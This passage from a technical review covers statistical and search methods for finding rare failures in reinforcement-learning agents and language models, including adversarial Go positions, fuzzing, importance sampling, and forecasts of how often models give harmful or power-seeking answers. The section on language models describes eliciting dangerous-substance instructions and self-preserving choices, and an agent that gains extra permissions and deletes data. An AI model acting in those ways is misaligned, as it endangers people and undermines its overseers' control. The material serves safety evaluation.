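(The paper's abstract gives 58 percent as the share of games with a losing move at 50 simulations. In the detailed results, that is the figure for misjudged winning chances, and the figure for losing moves is 68 percent.)

The 68 percent amounts to 13 games. The attack counts as successful in a game if just one of the candidate altered positions works, and there are about 600,000 candidates on average. The percentages therefore show that such positions exist in most games but don't measure how common the positions are.

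Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 percent of cases and agreed about the rest after longer discussion. They recognised every losing move by a network without search, but only 70 percent of those by programs with search, whose errors were subtler. For the other 30 percent, the only evidence of a mistake is the judge's verdict.

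Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and one of the two added stones is in KataGo's own colour, so the history implies that KataGo has just played a seemingly poor move. They also say that an attacker who could force KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Their own attack uses an opponent that can only play legal moves.

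Lan and colleagues' comments on that attack concern the scoring rules under which an early version won, not this objection. Wang and colleagues later found another attack that wins by capturing a large group of stones. Lan and colleagues do partly answer the objection elsewhere in their paper. They argue that a program with a general grasp of Go should be able to play on from any legal position, as a human can, but concede that they have no systematic way to steer a program into these positions.

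One of their experiments suggests that the move history matters. They noticed that the networks rely too heavily on the last move, so they averaged KataGo's output over two versions of the history, each ending in a different move. The attack's success rate against the network alone fell from 84 to 58 percent with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 percent with up to two. The added stones were still part of the history, so the history may also explain some of the remaining failures.

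Which side is right depends on what the program is for. In a match, KataGo chooses its own moves and should almost never meet such a history, so Wang and colleagues' objection seems correct. But people also use Go programs to review amateur games, in which both players make pointless moves, and Lan and colleagues' positions are a fair test for that use.

### How a bad specification shows up in the results

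Inputs that can't occur, or that leave the policy no safe action, inflate the failure count. The agent in Jumping World can't stand still, so it has to break the safety rule whenever all four neighbouring cells hold obstacles. This is one of sixteen sensor patterns, so a check that weights them equally would give every policy a violation rate of at least 6.25 percent. In an actual run, the pattern can occur only at the start, because an agent that has already moved has a free cell behind it. A tester should suspect this problem if retraining never gets the rate below some floor and different policies all fail on the same inputs.

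A rule can also forbid a sensible action. The 2023 paper gives "do not turn right if close to an obstacle" as a typical high-level rule. Taken literally, it forbids turning right when obstacles are ahead and to the left, although that may be the only way out. When a rule forbids sensible actions, policies with high success rates will have many violations, and training them to obey the rule will make them worse at the task. Continuing the simulation from the counterexamples will usually show that nothing bad happens.

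The opposite error, a rule set that misses the dangerous case, is harder to notice. The lidar rule above requires both outer beams to be clear, so it doesn't apply to an obstacle ahead with a wall close by on the left. Each of its five lidar intervals is 0.05 wide, so the box covers 0.05⁵, or about three ten-millionths, of all possible lidar readings. If the verifier finds no violation but the policy collides in simulation, the rules are probably incomplete. If the missing case is rare, though, the simulation will probably show no collisions either, and the tester won't learn of the gap from either result.

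Researchers often choose noise ranges for convenience. In Jumping World, Corsi and colleagues matched the range to the size of one grid cell so that they could draw the adversarial inputs on the map. The range matches the noise in their simulation, so the test is fair. But that noise is artificial, so the resulting rates can't be applied to a robot with a real position sensor. The test would count failures that the sensor would never cause if the range were too wide, and miss failures that it would cause if the range were too narrow. Repeating the test with several ranges shows how much the conclusion depends on the range.

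### Collecting rules automatically

Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli try to avoid the limits of handwritten rules by collecting rules during training. When the agent does something unsafe, such as colliding with an obstacle, their method, CROP, takes the observation from just before the event. It builds a small box around that observation, in which each reading can be up to ε lower. The new rule forbids the agent's last action everywhere in that box.

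CROP merges similar rules for the same action into one box that contains both. It keeps two rules separate if, for at least one reading, either rule's interval lies in a danger zone (0 to 0.09 in the paper's example) and the two intervals are more than 0.1 apart. It then samples 10,000 random points to estimate how often the policy breaks the rules, and subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. Marzari and colleagues report higher returns and fewer violations in robot navigation than with earlier methods.

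CROP removes much of the need for expert knowledge, but it can only learn from accidents that happen during training. A rare region produces no rule if the agent never enters it or enters it without an accident. The method also attributes each accident to the last action, although the real mistake may have come several steps earlier, when the robot could still have stopped. A merged box can also contain combinations of readings that occurred in neither accident, including some in which the forbidden action would be safe.

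Current testing tools do more to automate running tests than defining them. Gimitest, an open-source tool by Gross and colleagues, wraps the two functions that most simulators share, one that starts an episode and one that carries out a step. A tester can use it to set starting conditions that the simulator doesn't normally expose, add noise to observations and log every run. It can also pass a simulator's source code to GPT-4, a language model, which picks out parameters such as gravity or the mass of a cart and writes tests that vary them. The tester still has to decide which of those variations are realistic and what the policy should do in each.

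## Estimating rare failure rates by sampling

Once a tester has defined failure and chosen the starting conditions, the simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to run the policy many times and count the failures. For a good policy, the count is often zero. A count of zero still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is loose unless the number of runs is very large.

### What a clean record shows

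If a policy fails with probability p in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of N episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out every p that would have given it a chance of at most 5 percent:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so N episodes without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/N. Corsi and colleagues ran 500 episodes per Jumping World agent, so a run with no collisions only shows, at 95 percent confidence, that the collision rate is below about 0.6 percent. An agent that collides on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 61 percent chance of completing 500 episodes without a collision.

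Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company for which one car accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/N rule, the company would need 300 million miles without an accident to show that the car is worth deploying. (Their appendix says that a test of 2/p episodes has more than a 50 percent chance of missing every failure. By their own formula the chance is e⁻², or about 14 percent.)

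Measuring a failure rate takes more episodes than bounding it. When the rate is estimated by counting failures, its relative error is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of episodes and p is the true failure rate, so the error grows as failures get rarer (*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, 2026). Reducing the error to 10 percent therefore takes about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) calculates the number of episodes needed for a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails in about 0.036 percent of episodes. Observing one failure takes roughly 2,800 episodes on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

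A record without failures is also weaker evidence if the tester chose the agent because of it. Suppose that 50 agents each fail in 1 percent of episodes. Each has a 0.7 percent chance of completing 500 episodes without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does is 28 percent. The tester should run the chosen agent again on new episodes.

### Why steps don't count as trials

Corsi and colleagues' 500 episodes contain about 120,000 decisions, but N should usually be the number of episodes, because the decisions in an episode share a layout and a target, and each situation follows from the one before. The test therefore has only 500 independent trials, and the valid limit on the share of wrong decisions is 0.6 percent. Setting N to 120,000 would give a limit of 0.0025 percent. Suppose that in one layout out of 200, a wheeled robot drives too close to the wall for the whole episode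 without hitting it. Then 0.5 percent of its decisions are wrong, which is 200 times that limit, but a test with 500 random layouts still has an 8 percent chance of missing the problem.

The two calculations agree if every wrong decision ends the episode, as in Jumping World, because 0.6 percent per 240-step episode is 0.0025 percent per step. Episodes may also not be independent. If neither the policy nor the environment is random, running 50 fixed starts ten times each gives only 50 independent trials.

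The limit also applies only to the distribution that the episodes came from. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes this point about a system that detects people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999 percent, which means it misses at most one person in a million in its expected operating environment. That figure doesn't measure the miss rate on another line with different weather, or for people who are trying not to be seen. Retraining also produces a new policy, and episodes run with the old policy don't count toward the new one's limit.

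### Learning where to test from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did the founding study of rare failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning. They tested two kinds of agent. One controls a simulated humanoid, earns reward for standing, and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Its starting poses came from another agent's successful runs, which should exclude poses from which no agent could stay upright. The other kind drives a simulated racing car on randomly shaped tracks and fails if it hits a wall.

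After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test of 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent trained on, would have a 6.5 percent chance of recording no falls.

Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor, a network f(x) that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from the starting condition x. Evaluating the network takes much less computation than simulating an episode, so a tester can screen many starting conditions and run the agent only from the risky ones.

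The finished agent fails too rarely to train such a network. Running it for as long as the whole of training would produce only about three failures. Uesato and colleagues instead used failures from during training, when the agent was weaker. Each example recorded the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of random noise, if any, in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They discarded examples from the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often.

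They justify this with a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product, g(x) · h(θ), where g(x) measures how difficult the start is and h(θ) measures how fragile the agent is at stage θ of its training. Weaker agents fail more often, so they provide more examples from which to learn g. The value of h for the finished agent is hard to learn, but an error in it only multiplies all the predictions by the same constant, so the ranking of the starts stays the same.

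To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 random tracks), ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median and range, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes to the first failure.

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |
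| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

### Importance sampling

The tester deliberately chose difficult starts, so finding a failure in 33 episodes doesn't mean that the agent fails once in 33 episodes. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. Let P(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary testing and Q(x) its probability under the tester's distribution, called the proposal. Each failure from x counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures, and the estimated failure rate is the weighted count divided by the number of episodes.

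Suppose that 1 percent of starts are hard and the agent fails from them once in 1,000 episodes, while it never fails from the others. The failure rate is then one in 100,000, and 10,000 random episodes contain 0.1 failures on average. If the tester draws half of the 10,000 episodes from the hard starts, the sample contains 5 failures on average. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the average estimate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, or one in 100,000.

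The weights correct the average for other proposals too. If f\*(x) is the true failure probability from x, that start contributes

Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f\*(x) = P(x) · f\*(x)

to the expected estimate, and these terms add up to the failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true rate. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that Q(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

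Uesato and colleagues prove that the proposal Q with the lowest variance is proportional to P(x) · √f\*(x). The variance depends on Q only through the sum of P(x)² · f\*(x)/Q(x) over all starts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ P(x) · √f\*(x))², with equality exactly when Q is proportional to P · √f\*. So if two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, the tester should run it 10 times as often as the other. Running it 100 times as often would leave too few tests for the safer start, and a failure there would have such a large weight that the estimate would jump.

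The procedure uses the learned f in place of the unknown f\*. The tester draws an ordinary start, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discards it without running an episode. Each failure adds 1/√f(x) to the count, and the tester multiplies the result by the average of √f over a large sample of ordinary starts. A constant error in f also cancels out here.

Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability, took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it. For driving, it took 750 and 11,000. Uesato and colleagues established the true rates by running 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for driving. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed 34-fold for the humanoid and 14-fold for driving, much less than it did in the search for a single failure. An accurate estimate requires enough tests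 of every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate, while a search can stop at whichever failure is easiest to find.

They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents saved at regular intervals during training. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could only choose among them at random. With the predictor, the tester could choose an agent more than three times as reliable. Taking the last agent would have been a poor choice because reliability did not rise steadily during training.

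### When the finished agent fails in new ways

This assumes that the weak agents and the finished agent fail from similar starts. If the predictor assigns zero risk to a start from which the finished agent fails, the tester never runs that start, and the estimate stays too low no matter how many tests are run. If the predictor assigns that start a small positive risk, the estimate remains unbiased but is usually too low in any single test.

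Both can be true in the earlier example if it also includes another kind of start, which occurs once in 100,000 episodes and always causes a failure, but which the predictor treats as ordinary. The true failure rate is then two in 100,000. The half of the tests that the tester draws from ordinary starts has about a 5 percent chance of including one of these new starts. In the other 95 percent of cases, the average estimate is one in 100,000, half the true rate. When such a start is included, its weight is about 2, and this single failure raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole set of tests, but a tester normally runs the set only once.

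Uesato and colleagues' estimates came close to the true rates, so their predictors can't have missed much. But it took 20 million random humanoid episodes to confirm this, and the method is meant for testers who can't run that many. They mention two features that reduce the risk of missing failures. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the probability of failure, and the humanoid predictor was designed to output higher probabilities for starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests in parallel and using the random estimate if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it can't reveal failures that the predictor misses if they are also too rare for the random tests to find.

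The starts that cause failures may change during training. A simpler search reran the starts that had caused failures in training, and for one of the five humanoid agents, none of them caused a failure, although the agent failed from other starts. The predictor still worked for that agent, presumably because it had learned what difficult poses have in common.

### Newer methods for controllers

Mixing in a share ε of ordinary starts keeps Q above zero everywhere and every weight at or below 1/ε. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* uses such a mixture for its robots. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) first trains a model to find a failure-prone set of starts, then samples from a mixture and uses the bound on the weights to compute a high-confidence limit on the failure rate. But only the ordinary starts can reveal failures in a region the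 model missed. If they make up 10 percent of 10,000 episodes, the test is no more informative about that region than 1,000 random episodes would be, so by the 3/N rule a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent could go unnoticed.

*Learned Control Variates* keeps the ordinary distribution. The tester averages the predictor's outputs over a very large number of starts, then adds the average of outcome minus prediction over the episodes run. The estimate is unbiased for any predictor. But random episodes will rarely include a failure that the predictor missed, so a short test will usually overlook it with this method too.

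If the simulator provides a graded measure of danger, such as the smallest distance to another car, testers can approach the failure in stages. Subset simulation estimates the chance of reaching each stage given the one before, then multiplies these chances to get the failure probability. For a collision, the stages might be coming within two metres, coming within one metre, and hitting the other car. Six stages with a 10 percent chance each give a probability of one in a million, but testers never have to estimate a chance smaller than 10 percent. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, describes a version that learns realistic scenarios from traffic data and randomly changes them to produce increasingly dangerous ones. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many parameters are a problem.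 Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with such techniques because their failure signal was only yes or no.

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to choose disturbances, such as wind or sensor errors, at every step. This agent earns more reward for more probable routes to failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships, and an earlier study used it to find the most likely mid-air collisions between aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system. Like other guided searches, it finds failures but doesn't estimate their rate, because the failure rate is the total probability of all routes to failure and the search returns only the most likely ones.

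Learned failure samplers are meant to reproduce the whole range of failures in their natural proportions. They often use diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) tested a diffusion model on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. The model's samples matched the true distribution of failures more closely than the baseline methods' samples did. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21.34 percent of the sensor-noise patterns the model generated led to a collision.

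The 2025 paper also tested the older cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples so far. In one scenario, it produced too few failures of two kinds and far too many of a rare kind. Estimating the failure rate with such a distribution would give the underrepresented failures large weights and make the estimate unstable. Diffusion samples are more balanced, but the tester can't estimate a rate from them without also knowing how likely the sampler was to produce each one.

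### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

A company may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then handle billions. The model's answer to a given prompt usually varies, so each prompt has some probability of producing a particular harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that haven't occurred yet. Even if a prompt never produces the harmful answer in testing, the tester can compute the probability of a specific answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to successive tokens (words or parts of words).

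They convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ often falls along a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 prompts, those scores correspond to shares from 1 percent down to 0.1 percent. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, they extend the line to a share of 0.001 percent and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

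Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 250, for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so some of the others must have been far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test, and the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

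They also forecast how likely models with different instructions were to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The probabilities here were much larger, so this task was probably easier.

The forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. The experiments cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecasts can also miss isolated adversarial regions. If only one unusual phrase triggers a failure and similar phrases don't make it more likely, the ten highest scores don't reflect it.

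### Estimating the probability of a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random text to small language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They could check their estimates against the true probabilities, which they knew from 4.3 billion random inputs and which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for most of the target tokens to be the top choice even once in random testing.

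Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples each input token independently, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses random inputs instead of searching for ones that produce the target. For each input, it records the network's internal state just before the output and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and they can be uncorrelated without being independent.

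The table converts Wu and Hilton's mean squared logarithmic errors into typical error factors, so a factor of 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

| Model | Best constant guess | Logit decomposition | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
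| 4 layers | 14 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that can estimate failure rates without finding a failure. Their example is a program that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

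The errors in the table are also smaller than a tester could expect in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't have those probabilities. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while logit decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

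Parulekar and Liu propose a staged method like subset simulation that works on the network's internal states. When the scoring penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beats logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, logit decomposition can do better because it tends to overestimate. A tester deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer that bias. Both studies cover only single tokens, random inputs and very small models, so neither shows that these methods would work for an agent that carries out a long task.

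Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, move closer to that case by fixing the prompt and estimating how often the model's random choices lead to a specified outcome. They train a copy of the model, with slightly altered parameters, to produce the outcome more often. The importance weight of an answer is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models can make the importance weights of long answers very unequal. They therefore penalise the copy for drifting too far from the original.

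They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The results were easiest to check when the event was certain tokens appearing in the output. For such events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training of the copy. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, errors stayed on average within a factor of about 16 in 95 percent of repeated runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an earlier method that makes harmful answers more likely by shifting the model's internal activations, which requires examples of the harmful behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues, that method improved efficiency 10- to 20-fold for harmful answers with probabilities around one in 10,000.

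Yang and colleagues' method needs no such examples, but it needs a training signal that points towards the failure. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal might be the probability of the delete command. A signal that scores too many answers highly only wastes samples. But if the agent can also destroy the data by overwriting it, and the signal ignores that, the altered copy will rarely overwrite data. The weights of the observed failures can then look stable even though the estimate omits a large part of the risk.

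## Searching for failures in simulation and in altered observations

A tester who only wants examples of failures, perhaps to study or repair them, can run the tests that seem most likely to fail and doesn't need weights to correct for that choice. Some searches vary the starting conditions of an episode and keep the policy's observations accurate, while others keep the situation the same and slightly alter what the policy observes.

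### Fuzzing the starting conditions

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. For a reinforcement-learning policy, the input is usually a starting condition, such as a car's position and speed. The tool repeats four steps:

1. Choose a seed from a pool of starting conditions.
2. Mutate the seed by changing some of its values.
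3. Run a whole episode from the new start and check whether it fails.
4. Add the new start to the pool if the episode was informative.

Fuzzers differ mainly in which runs they treat as informative. MDPFuzz, an early example, favours seeds with low returns because a low-scoring run may have come close to failing. Its original version also favours runs that visit states unlike those in earlier runs. CureFuzz measures novelty by training one network to predict the output of another whose weights are fixed, so a large prediction error indicates an unfamiliar situation. QDFuzz looks for low-scoring runs that differ in how the agent behaves, and SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. G-Model trains a diffusion model on normal tests and adjusts it to generate starting states that lead to unusual final states.

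A learned failure predictor, like the one Uesato and colleagues used, can also guide the search. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) uses one to find episodes in which a team of agents divides its reward unevenly, for example because two predators chase the prey while a third lags far behind. It scores each episode by how evenly the agents shared the reward, by the predictor's estimate of the probability of a fair outcome, and by the policy's uncertainty, which is high where the policy rates several actions about equally and a small change could alter its choice. With 18,000 episodes per search, FairTest found on average about three times as many unfair episodes as the strongest competing method. The tester added the fairness requirement, whereas the policies were trained to maximise the team's total reward, so an unfair episode needn't involve a mistake under their own objective.

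### When reward is a poor guide

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) argues that returns offer little guidance once an agent is well trained. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a point for each step, up to 500. Every successful run scores 500, so the return can't distinguish a starting state that nearly led to failure from an easy one. A graded measure, such as the pole's largest tilt, might distinguish them.

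Low returns can also be a misleading guide to failures. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad after an initial push. Some successful landings after weak pushes scored low, although the failures lay elsewhere, so a search for low returns would run many tests in the wrong place. Such a search is better suited to Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses a point per step. From starting states near the failures, the car succeeds slowly and so gets low returns.

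Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, ignores returns and relies on the tester's knowledge of what makes the task hard. It works as follows:

1. For each starting value, the tester names the hardest setting. In Cart Pole this is either extreme of the range, and in Mountain Car it is a standstill near the bottom of the valley.
2. The program picks the first start at random.
3. For each later start, the program finds the setting of every starting value that is furthest from those already tested. It takes the value with the largest such distance, relative to its range, and fixes it at or near that setting.
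4. The program keeps only the earlier tests with a similar setting for that value and repeats step 3 for the remaining values, until the new start is complete.
5. If the hardest settings are in the middle of the range, the program flips each half of the range, so that tests at the edges move to the middle.

Suppose a value ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 away from the nearest test, while the edge at 1 is 0.3 away. The next test therefore uses 1, and the one after that uses 0.5. The method reaches the edges early because an edge has neighbours on only one side. It never uses the results of earlier tests, so the tester can generate the whole list of tests in advance.

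Lin and colleagues tried this on four agents that rarely fail. In 100,000 random tests, the Cart Pole agent failed 226 times, the Lunar Lander agent 164 times, the Mountain Car agent 56 times, and a simulated humanoid with 47 starting values 112 times. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 searches.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
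|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QDFuzz | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58 to 87 percent fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. The 58 percent figure, for the humanoid, is probably too high. A failure rate of 112 in 100,000 implies that random testing needs about 890 tests on average to find the first failure, so it seems to have needed more than that by chance in these 20 searches. Against 890 tests, the reduction is 41 percent. The method's lead over CureFuzz and QDFuzz on the humanoid is also not statistically significant.

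MDPFuzz's low count of 96 tests in Mountain Car excludes the 2,000 successful starts that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz each received beforehand. With those included, MDPFuzz needed about as many tests as random testing. In Cart Pole, collecting 2,000 successful starts at random would have revealed four or five failures. Even without counting these starts, random testing beat all four older methods in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

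Prior Random Testing depends on a good guess about where the task is hardest. In Mountain Car, the failures lay to one side of the valley floor, so the guess was somewhat off and the search took longer. An agent can also succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one, so the method still has to spread some tests over the rest of the range.

### Blocks and points

Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of nine agents, three each for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, with up to 100,000 tests per agent. Many failures formed "block-shaped" clusters near the settings they had expected to be hardest. Agents trained with different algorithms in the same environment had such clusters, so their location seems to depend more on the task than on the training method. Other failures, called "point-shaped", were isolated and lay away from the hard settings.

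Some of the isolated failures may belong to small regions that happened to contain only one test. A grid of 100,000 tests allows about 316 settings per value when it covers two starting values, but only about 18 when it covers Cart Pole's four. A tester could check whether an isolated failure belongs to a small region by running many more tests close to it. Lin and colleagues did not try to map the humanoid's failures, since even two settings for each of its 47 values would give about 140 trillion combinations.

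### The number and variety of failures

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran random testing, the same four older methods and SeqDivFuzz for 12 hours each in three environments, and repeated every run five times. In MountainCar, they varied only the car's starting position. BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, has 15 starting values. CARLA, a driving simulator, has 66, which set the route, the weather and the other vehicles, and the fuzzers could change 63 of them. The agents had failed 1.1 percent of 1,000 random tests in MountainCar, 1.6 percent in BipedalWalker and 7.2 percent in CARLA.

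Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second policy, trained independently, succeeded from the same start. These reference policies failed 0, 0 and 2.5 percent of random tests. This rule excludes impossible tests, but it can also miss genuine failures that the two policies share.

In another respect, the counts can overstate the variety of failures, because two failures count separately if the seed or the path of the episode differs. Kang and colleagues therefore also grouped the failed episodes into clusters of similar behaviour. In one BipedalWalker cluster the robot fell forwards while moving slowly, and in another it fell backwards. The table gives averages over the five runs.

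| Method | MountainCar failures | BipedalWalker failures | BipedalWalker clusters | CARLA failures | CARLA clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

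In MountainCar, random testing found nearly as many failures as MDPFuzz and more than the other four methods. Random testing spends no time choosing tests, so it ran about 627,000 of them, compared with 446,000 for MDPFuzz. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found 49 percent more failures than random testing, which again came second. QDFuzz found failures in 5.6 percent of its tests, a higher rate than either of these methods, but it ran fewer than a third as many tests as random testing.

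CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every BipedalWalker run, which is the number of seeds it started with. Kang and colleagues say that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard so many seeds that they ran out of tests within four hours in MountainCar and eight in BipedalWalker. Both methods' totals are therefore low partly because they stopped early.

Simulation is slow in CARLA, so every method ran only about 2,000 tests, and random testing lost its speed advantage. About 15 percent of MDPFuzz's tests failed, compared with 6.6 percent of random tests. But across five runs, the standard deviation of the failure total was 55 percent of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68 percent for QDFuzz, so the results are weak evidence for the exact ranking. G-Model had a smaller lead over random testing, but that lead varied much less between runs.

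MDPFuzz's CARLA failures were also very similar. They fell into two clusters, probably the fewest the grouping method can return, while random testing found about half as many failures in six clusters. A tester who plans to retrain the agent on the failures may prefer the smaller, more varied set. Varied starting conditions can still lead to similar behaviour. SeqDivFuzz's failing starts in BipedalWalker formed eight clusters on average, but the episodes formed only two. The seeds that led to failures hardly overlapped between methods, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

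MDPFuzz did best in Kang and colleagues' experiment but worse than random testing in Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole experiment. One reason is that Lin and colleagues counted the tests up to the first failure, while Kang and colleagues counted all failures in 12 hours. Once a fuzzer finds one failing start, it can mutate it to find many similar ones, which raises the total but doesn't help it find the first. Kang and colleagues' agents also failed much more often. In addition, Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz, after a replication study found that simpler rules often worked better than its original measure of novelty. For a very reliable agent, it makes sense to begin with random testing or Prior Random Testing and switch to MDPFuzz once there is a failure to mutate.

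### A formal model of altered observations

A policy can also fail from an ordinary starting state if its observations are wrong. Gross and colleagues give the example of a spaceship whose sensors overstate its altitude, so it fires its thrusters too late and crashes. The spaceship's true position still follows the usual physics.

The standard model of this situation is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. (A Markov decision process is a model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, credits the model to Zhang and colleagues, who published it in 2020. At each step:

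1. The environment is in a true state s, which the adversary sees.
2. The adversary picks an altered observation h(s) from a permitted set B(s), usually all observations in which no reading differs from the true one by more than ε.
3. The policy sees only h(s) and chooses an action a from π(· | h(s)).
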